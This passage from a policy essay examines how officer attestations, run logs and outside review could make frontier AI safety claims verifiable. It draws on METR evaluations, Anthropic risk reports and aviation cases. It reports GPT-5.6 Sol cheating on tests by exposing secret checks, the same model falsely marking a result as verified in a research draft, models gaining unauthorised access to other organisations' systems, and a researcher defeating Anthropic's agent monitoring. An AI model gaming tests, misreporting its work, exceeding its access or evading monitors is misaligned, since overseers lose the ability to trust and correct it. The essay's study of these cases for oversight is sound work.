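The signature works if the officer has to state that the report includes all runs. An officer who hides the four failures then makes a false statement about a simple fact, and everyone who took part in those runs knows it is false. But the law also has to specify how the runs count. The table compares the dangerous model with a safer one whose true success rate is 16%.

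| Rule for passing | True rate 24% (should fail) | True rate 16% (should pass) |
|---|---|---|
| A single run is under 20% | 21% pass | 73% pass |
| The best of five is under 20% | 69% pass | Over 99% pass |
| The average of five is under 20% | 6% pass | 95% pass |
| All five are under 20% | Under 0.1% pass | 20% pass |

Averaging five runs works best here. Requiring every run to pass would block the dangerous model almost every time, but it would also block the safer one four times out of five, which would give developers a legitimate complaint and a motive to hide runs.

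Real tests are less random than this. If a model always solved the same 12 tasks and never solved the other 38, every run would score 24%, and the developer could not get a lower score by repeating the test. It could still try different prompts or tools until one set-up produced a lower score, so the statement about all runs has to cover runs with changed set-ups too.

### Writing the plan down first

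A run log does the same job as the signature without relying on anyone's honesty, as long as it starts before the first run. The testing software would add an entry whenever someone started a run, so the log would include runs that crashed or that staff abandoned. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so removing an entry would break the chain. The developer would send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day so that the developer couldn't rebuild the whole chain later.

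As with hardware attestation, the officer's statement still has to cover runs on other systems. An examiner could look for unexplained computing time, but 50 short tasks might use too little to notice.

Developers could also register evaluations in advance, as drug companies register clinical trials. Before the first run, the developer would file the tasks, the set-up, the effort limit, the number of runs and the rule for passing. It would also state which tasks it might exclude and how it would count cheating. To keep the tasks secret, it could file a digital fingerprint of them instead, which it could use later to prove that nobody had changed them.

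Registering frontier AI evaluations this way does not seem to be an established practice. It is difficult partly because developers test many versions during training and often learn what to measure as they go. Registration would suit the few tests used to determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Staff could explore freely in other tests, provided the log included them. They could also amend a registered plan, giving a date and a reason, so that a reviewer could see whether they changed it before or after the results.

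### What METR asks and what it can check

METR comes closest to combining the two tools by collecting written assurances from a developer alongside its own tests. It introduced an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. METR had three weeks for the evaluation, and OpenAI supplied all the key background information METR asked for. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

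The public can't read those answers in full. In an online comment, Sato, a METR employee, listed three things that METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. But an investigator would need the exact wording to decide whether an answer was false.

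METR published a fuller summary of OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and stated that it had assumed the answers were true without independently verifying them.

| What OpenAI stated | What METR could check |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | Partly. METR looked for deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts, found none, and compared the results with other benchmarks |
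| No direct training pressure had taught the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Very little. METR could read some of the reasoning but did not report seeing the training records |
| OpenAI had no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results | Very little. Any such evidence would be in OpenAI's own files |
| OpenAI had shared any method or tool known to improve performance drastically | Partly. METR tried the Codex tools, which did worse, but couldn't rule out others |
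| OpenAI didn't rely on the model for critical safety work | METR reported no check |

These are sensible questions. The statement about contradictory evidence closely resembles the one an officer would sign under an attestation law, and it would cover hidden runs bad enough to contradict the result. But METR's published report names no officer who vouched for the answers and mentions no penalty for a false answer.

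METR took the approach further in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and used a questionnaire to gather private information from the companies. The *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR relied partly on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved.

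A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic with access to internal systems. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher tested the software that monitors Anthropic's agents and disabled or fooled it with only modest effort. A company could truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether it monitors its agents, but METR wouldn't learn from that answer how easily someone could switch the monitoring off. METR thinks current models would find the same attack very hard, because the researcher's notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the software had been able to read them.

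### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, access to the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's Codex tools and updated answers to key items from the questionnaire. METR had more to work with than for GPT-5 but still couldn't produce a reliable score.

Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol complicated METR's evaluation. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or breaks a task's rules to get a better score. In its trial submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code that revealed a task's secret checks. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

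| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

An officer could truthfully certify any of these three figures. The strictest treatment of cheating produces the lowest score, which suits a developer that wants to show its model isn't dangerous. But that score may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts doesn't help much either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

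Cheating had affected results far less a few months earlier. METR's software and staff found 14 cheating runs among 385 by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them as successes raised the model's time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

METR did not regard any of the GPT-5.6 Sol figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So when METR's own test became less reliable, its conclusion depended more on information from the company under review. A signed attestation would have been most useful for that information.

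OpenAI summarized METR's findings in the system card. It reported the unusual rate of cheating and METR's doubts about the result, but gave none of the three figures. It suggested that the cheating might come from better instruction following and from training that made the model more persistent. Nothing in the summary appears to be false, and it links to METR's report. But someone who read only the card would not have learned that the estimates differed by a factor of more than twenty.

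### Who approves the text

OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. METR also said it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

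OpenAI's contracts with outside testers give it control over what they publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from these agreements, which require testers to submit their work for written approval before publishing it. Under the agreements, the output of an unreleased model is confidential, as is anything the tester discovers by using it. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. It also told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards.

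METR is unusually well placed to resist pressure because it accepts no payment for these evaluations, though companies give it free access and tokens. It has also continued this work, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and a second round of company-wide risk assessments from August to October.

A law could let the developer remove trade secrets but not conclusions, and have the examiner send the full text straight to the regulator, as the FRONTIER Act would require of verifiers.

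### How an honest officer could certify something false

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. This check is only useful if training hasn't taught the model to hide things in its reasoning. During training, another AI model often grades the answers, and higher grades reinforce the behaviour that led to them. If the grader can also see the reasoning, it may give a lower grade for an alarming thought, and the model may learn to stop writing such thoughts while still acting on them.

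In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of several recent models during part of their training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account. Redwood saw an early draft of that account, and OpenAI added information in response to its questions. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. OpenAI found the error only after building software to detect this kind of grading and using it to scan earlier training runs.

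Suppose an officer had certified, before anyone ran that scan, that "no grader saw this model's reasoning during training". The certificate would have been false even if everyone the officer asked, including the engineers, had answered honestly.

The usual evidence package wouldn't have revealed the error, because test transcripts don't record what a grader saw months earlier. A reviewer would have needed the training code and settings, and would have had to think of checking them. The error also matters to outsiders, because METR cited OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought as one reason it found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring.

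OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little harm. It found no easily measured difference in the grades when graders could see the reasoning, and its measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. But it described a case the public evidence couldn't exclude. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one affected attempt in a thousand, and the grader had marked down only those attempts, the model might have learned to stop mentioning the goal while both of OpenAI's measures stayed the same.

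An outsider can't judge how likely that is without knowing how much training the model received, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought it unlikely but couldn't share why. Redwood considered the account reasonable for a reader who trusts OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects it of choosing its evidence selectively. An examiner with confidential access could have asked for the amount of training.

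Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Graders saw the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models, including Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.4 Thinking card on 24 April 2026, but the card's section on reasoning doesn't mention OpenAI's own accident. The update may have come before the discovery, but a certificate with a duty to correct would have required the company to revise the card afterwards.

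The wording of a certificate can reduce the problem. The companies in METR's risk report stated that they had not *intentionally* trained reasoning to look legible, which would be true even if they had done so by accident. An officer should instead state which check the company ran, on what date and with what result. That statement is still true if the check missed something, and readers know how far to rely on it. An officer who reports a check that nobody ran has lied about a fact that is easy to prove.

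### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is for the invented hacking test, with five registered runs and a limit of 20% on their average. It also covers who or what wrote the results, because AI agents now produce part of the record, and OpenAI's monitoring caught one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, updating a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not.

> I am the chief technology officer. I have read the full report on this test and questioned the people who ran it. After reasonable inquiry, I state that:
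>
> 1. **Model.** The company tested the version identified in the report. The report lists every difference between that version and the released version.
> 2. **Runs.** The report includes every run of this test on this model, with any set-up, including runs that staff stopped or discarded.
> 3. **Plan.** The company registered the rule for passing before the first run. The report gives the date and reason for every later change.
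> 4. **Set-up and effort.** The report describes the prompts, tools, filters and limits. I know of no other set-up that substantially raises the score.
> 5. **Exclusions and cheating.** The report lists every excluded task. It gives the score with cheating counted as failure, counted as success and left out.
> 6. **Leaks.** On the date shown, staff searched the training data for the test's questions and answers. The report gives the result.
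> 7. **Recognition.** The report states how often the model's reasoning showed that it suspected a test.
> 8. **Training.** On the date shown, staff scanned the training runs for graders with access to the model's reasoning. The report gives the result.
> 9. **Authorship.** The report identifies every part that an AI system wrote or graded, and the person who checked it.
> 10. **Contrary evidence.** Except for those listed in the annex, I know of no result that contradicts the report's conclusion and no employee who disputes it.
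>
> I will correct this certificate promptly if I learn that any part of it is wrong. I declare under penalty of perjury that it is true.

The officer doesn't certify that the model is safe, or even that the test was good. The developer would submit the following evidence with the certificate, and an examiner could check each statement against it.

| Statement | Evidence to submit | How an examiner could check it |
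|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions; a list of changes | Compare the fingerprints and retest after any important change |
| 2. Runs | The complete run log; records of computing use | Match the log to the fingerprints sent each day; look for unexplained use |
| 3. Plan | The registered plan and dated amendments | Compare the plan with the log |
| 4. Set-up and effort | Prompts, code and settings; scores at several levels of effort | Rerun some tasks with better tools and a higher limit |
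| 5. Exclusions and cheating | All transcripts, including those for excluded tasks; the reason for each decision | Recount a random sample, including runs that nobody flagged |
| 6. Leaks | The search method and its results | Repeat the search where the developer keeps the data |
| 7. Recognition | The model's unedited reasoning; the instructions given to any AI monitor | Read a random sample, knowing that unwritten suspicions won't appear |
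| 8. Training | The scanning software, grader code and training settings | Run the scan again on a few training runs chosen at random |
| 9. Authorship | Logs of what AI agents wrote, changed or graded | Recalculate the main results from the raw data |
| 10. Contrary evidence | Sub-certificates, internal reviews and recorded objections | Interview the people who signed, and anyone who declined to |

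## Applying both tools to safety cases

The specimen certificate for test scores doesn't state whether the model is safe enough to release, which is what a regulator most wants to know. A developer addresses that question in a safety case, which argues from the scores to a conclusion about the world. Suppose the model averaged 12% in the invented hacking test, below the 20% limit. A very short safety case might read as follows.

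| Step | Kind of claim | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model solved an average of 12% of the tasks in five registered runs | Observed fact | The log omits a run |
| 2. A model that solves fewer than 20% can't seriously help anyone attack a power grid | Expert judgement | The experts misjudge what an attacker needs |
| 3. Better tools won't raise the score above 20% within a year | Forecast | Somebody releases a much better tool in June |
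| 4. The model is therefore safe enough to release for a year | Judgement that rests on the other three | Any of the above, or a danger nobody considered |

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has the same mixture. Experts choose the danger thresholds, and the developer leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement in tools and prompts. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

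An officer can sign step 1 as written. For step 2, the officer can truthfully attest only that certain experts reached this view by a certain method. For step 3, the officer can attest that this was the company's real estimate on a given date, and for step 4, that he or she believes it and has described the basis for that belief.

Suppose a careful reader is 99% sure of step 1, 90% sure of step 2 and 80% sure of step 3, and that the three are independent. The chance that all of them hold is

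0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.71.

If a signature and a complete file removed all doubt about step 1, the figure would rise only to 0.72. Most of the doubt is about steps 2 and 3, where even an honest officer with perfect records may be wrong.

### When an opinion is actionable

American securities law has a workable rule for statements of belief. Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors in 2005 that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued. They relied on a law that makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in a share offering, even if the company didn't know they were false. Officers who sign the offering document are also liable unless they can show they made a reasonable investigation.

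In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue over an opinion in three situations, which carry over easily to a safety case:

- **The speaker doesn't believe it.** An officer writes "we believe the model is safe enough" after telling a colleague that it isn't.
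- **The opinion contains a false fact.** An officer writes "we believe the model is safe because it failed every hacking task", but it solved six.
- **The speaker omits facts about the basis for the opinion, and the omission misleads a reasonable reader.** The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An officer who vouches for a model that nobody has tested for hacking would be in much the same position.

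The third rule applies to the officer who never asked, and nobody has to prove what the officer secretly thought. But it doesn't require a company to disclose every fact that weighs against its stated opinion. The Court wrote that a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved the practice. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied the decision and ruled for the drug company Sanofi, which had told investors it was optimistic about a new drug without disclosing that the FDA had criticised the design of its trials. The court reasoned that sophisticated investors would expect that kind of dialogue with a regulator.

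That rule may be fair to investors, who can spread their money over many companies, but it is a poor one for catastrophic risk, where the junior engineer may be the only person who has noticed the problem. An AI law should therefore require the officer to list known dissent, rather than leave a court to decide later whether a reasonable reader would have wanted to know about it.

### Nimrod: nobody read the file

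On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The aircraft's recent safety case should have identified this danger.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) presented the findings of the official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. BAE Systems had written the safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team had accepted it, and another company, QinetiQ, had supported it as independent adviser. The review found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and did not disclose how much remained.

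The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

BAE's failure was partly a misleading omission, which an officer's certificate might have deterred. But the customer and the adviser, QinetiQ, could have discovered the open hazards by reading the reports. Disclosure failed because neither did, and QinetiQ's approval made matters worse by suggesting that an outsider had checked. A reviewer of an AI safety case should have to sign a statement of specific facts, such as which files they read, which tests they repeated and how many questions remain open. QinetiQ could hardly have signed such a statement without reading the reports or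 lying.

Haddon-Cave also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind their writers that the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

### The 737 MAX: a certificate and an incomplete file

Applicants for approval of a new aircraft design in the United States already have to use both tools. They must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how the design meets each requirement and submit a statement certifying that they have complied. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees.

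The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far.

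In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need. The group didn't know that the MCAS software now worked at low speeds, so it left MCAS out of its report, and pilots' manuals and training didn't cover it. Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change, but the information hadn't reached this group.

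One of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, had discovered the change in a simulator in November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Boeing's safety analysis also depended on a forecast that pilots would respond to a fault in MCAS within about four seconds. In 2020 a House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Under *Omnicare*, the statement "we believe pilots will react in time" would be hard to defend if Boeing had left out that test.

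Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Applicants must now disclose safety-critical information, including how any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot works and how it can fail. They must also report later changes. A company that knowingly withholds such information can face a civil penalty, and an individual who knowingly lies about it on a company's behalf can lose their airline pilot's licence. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and the Act forbids their managers from interfering with that work.

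Congress kept the applicant's certificate but made the duty to disclose much more specific. A safety-case law could do the same by naming the most important information to disclose, such as any change to a model's permissions after the main tests, and by requiring that the whole file be sent to everyone who must use it to make a decision.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has produced the closest thing to a series of public safety cases for frontier models. The first, in October 2025, concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they chose the term "risk report" because they were describing the level of risk, not claiming to have reached a level set in advance. They concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but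 not negligible.

METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it and samples of test data. Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, which would allow anyone who knew an answer was wrong to object.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The problem came to light only because someone who understood why the answer mattered asked a follow-up question.

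METR also wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It interviewed only one before publication, and found no substantial inconsistency. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the argument was too confident in places. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad motive, might be simple enough for a model to do without writing out its reasoning.

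In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions. Some of the answers settled its objections, and others revealed new flaws. Anthropic told METR that a scan of its training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them, though staff had then done a basic review of those tasks. It also disclosed problems with an experiment on secret sabotage. The model was probably less capable of secret sabotage than Anthropic had reported, which was reassuring, but the error made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

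The public can't check the answers that Anthropic gave in private, so it has to trust METR's judgement that they were good enough. METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original report and a revised version, and it advises people to use the first. This is a sensible safeguard, because if only the final review appeared, a developer could submit a weak argument, let the examiner repair it and seem to have been careful from the start.

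Anthropic's case also relied on a survey of 16 employees. Another report that month cited the survey as evidence that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the danger threshold. Five had at first given more worrying answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) stated that all five had then changed their answers. METR later learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question.

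The statement about the survey was therefore a false factual claim within an expert judgement, and METR had repeated it in its first review. A certificate covering the raw answers would have been more useful than one covering the conclusion. The survey was also too crude to show that the risk was very low, because the most reassuring answer it offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It had also seen only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees.

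### From five redactions to most of the evidence

METR judges redactions by what kind of information the company removed, whether its stated reasons are right, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affects any of METR's disagreements. In 2025, METR found the redactions small and justified. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public summary of one important redaction. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one without much downside, and that another needed a more accurate label, but none of the five greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

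By November 2026 the balance between disclosure and attestation had changed. METR had spent months studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal metrics and staff. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean the public can no longer check the most important part of the argument.

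The dispute was over a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help. In August Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold in July.

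A consultant's commentary, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), gives some idea of what the redactions hid. According to Brinsa, the public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. If this account is accurate, the public statement may have been a sincere opinion that sounded more certain than its basis warranted. A court applying *Omnicare* could reasonably rule either way, because Anthropic had also told the public that its confidence had fallen.

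Even people with the full evidence didn't all interpret it the same way. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Complete disclosure wouldn't make reviewers agree, but it would let them argue about the right issues.

The terms of METR's work have improved. In the reviews of early 2026, Anthropic could veto publication. It kept that right, but didn't use it, for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review of part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote it after seeing the internal report but no supporting files. For the November assessment, Anthropic could only redact text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing text. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR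 team was getting access much like an employee's.

Preparing files for an outsider can uncover a mistake. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that a wider search of some 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

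### Claims that tests of behaviour can't settle

Some claims in a safety case may be impossible to verify with either tool. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no test of a model's behaviour can verify that it has no hidden goal, because a model that conceals a goal whenever it is being tested produces the same test results as a model that never had one. The paper accepts that such tests work well for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability.

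The argument is strongest for a model that hides perfectly. Let r be the chance, before testing, that a model has a hidden goal, and h the chance that a model with such a goal would pass every test. If a model without one always passes, the chance that a model has a hidden goal after passing is

r × h / (r × h + 1 − r).

| Chance that a model with a hidden goal passes (h) | Chance of a hidden goal after passing, if r = 5% |
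|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

So tests give some evidence of absence, as long as the developer can show that h is low. Repeating a test that the model recognises won't lower h, because a model that hid its goal the first time will probably hide it again.

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. This was the only one of the report's four key claims on which METR recorded its view as "uncertain". METR expected that the model could tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and wanted Anthropic to study how this affected the model's behaviour. As models become better at recognising tests and hiding things, h will rise, and a clean result will be weaker evidence that a model has no misaligned goals.

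Seth and Sankarapu overstate what SB 53 requires. They rate the gap between what it requires and what outsiders can verify as one of the widest, but the law doesn't require developers to prove that a model has no hidden goals. They also write that it dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, but it has smaller ones. Their argument applies better to claims developers make voluntarily. For example, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

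Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. A linear probe, for example, is a simple program that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But a probe might detect something that merely accompanies deception in the examples used to build it. They consider this the strongest objection to their proposal, and would require three different kinds of internal evidence to agree. They think outsiders could run the simpler checks in sealed hardware on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but not yet the full set on the largest models. They would reconsider their proposal if evaluators began to routinely catch hidden goals before release without looking inside models.

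For now, an officer who certified that a frontier model has no hidden goals would be signing a claim that nobody knows to be true. Threatening the officer with prison wouldn't make it true, and neither would giving a reviewer all the company's files.

### Who should answer for what

A law could avoid asking for such certificates by dividing the safety case according to what each person can know. Officers would attest that the facts are accurate, that the safety case is complete, and that it includes any dissent they know of. Reviewers would receive the full argument and all the evidence. The company would publish its forecasts with reasons, but nobody would certify them as true. The table shows this division for the invented hacking case.

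| Step | What the officer signs | What the reviewer gets and does | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Average score of 12% | The score is accurate and the report includes every run | Gets the logs and transcripts; repeats some runs | The score and the method |
| 2. Below 20% means no serious help | The file names every expert consulted and includes every objection | Gets the experts' full reasoning; gives a signed opinion on it | The main reasons, without details that would help an attacker |
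| 3. No rise above 20% within a year | The file contains every estimate the company made | Compares the public estimate with the internal ones | "We think there is an 80% chance of this", with reasons and a date |
| 4. Safe enough to release | I believe this, and the file includes every fact I know of that contradicts it | Gets the whole argument; states where they disagree and what they couldn't check | The conclusion, with the reviewer's opinion beside it |

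The reviewer would also sign a statement listing the files they had read, to prevent a failure like that of the Nimrod safety case. How much they could verify would still depend on the level of the audit.

Developers might respond by presenting awkward facts as forecasts. A company might write "We expect our filters to block most attacks" when it has already tested the filters and found that they don't. The officer's statement that the file is complete would then be false unless the file included the test result. If the company published an estimate of 80% after its staff had settled on 50%, the file would also have to include the staff's estimate.

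A regulator can't punish a company for one honest forecast that fails, but it can track how often the company's forecasts fail. If a developer makes 20 independent forecasts at 90% confidence, about two should fail. Six or more failures would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so a regulator that saw six could reasonably trust the next forecast less and demand a wider safety margin. This works for frequent, modest predictions, such as next quarter's test scores. It can't work for the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to check the estimates.

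The division leaves a gap in accountability. If everyone reports honestly and the reviewer agrees, but the model still causes a disaster, no one has signed anything false. Strict liability for the harm could fill that gap. Requiring officers to swear to a forecast would not, because they would either refuse to sign or learn to sign without meaning it.
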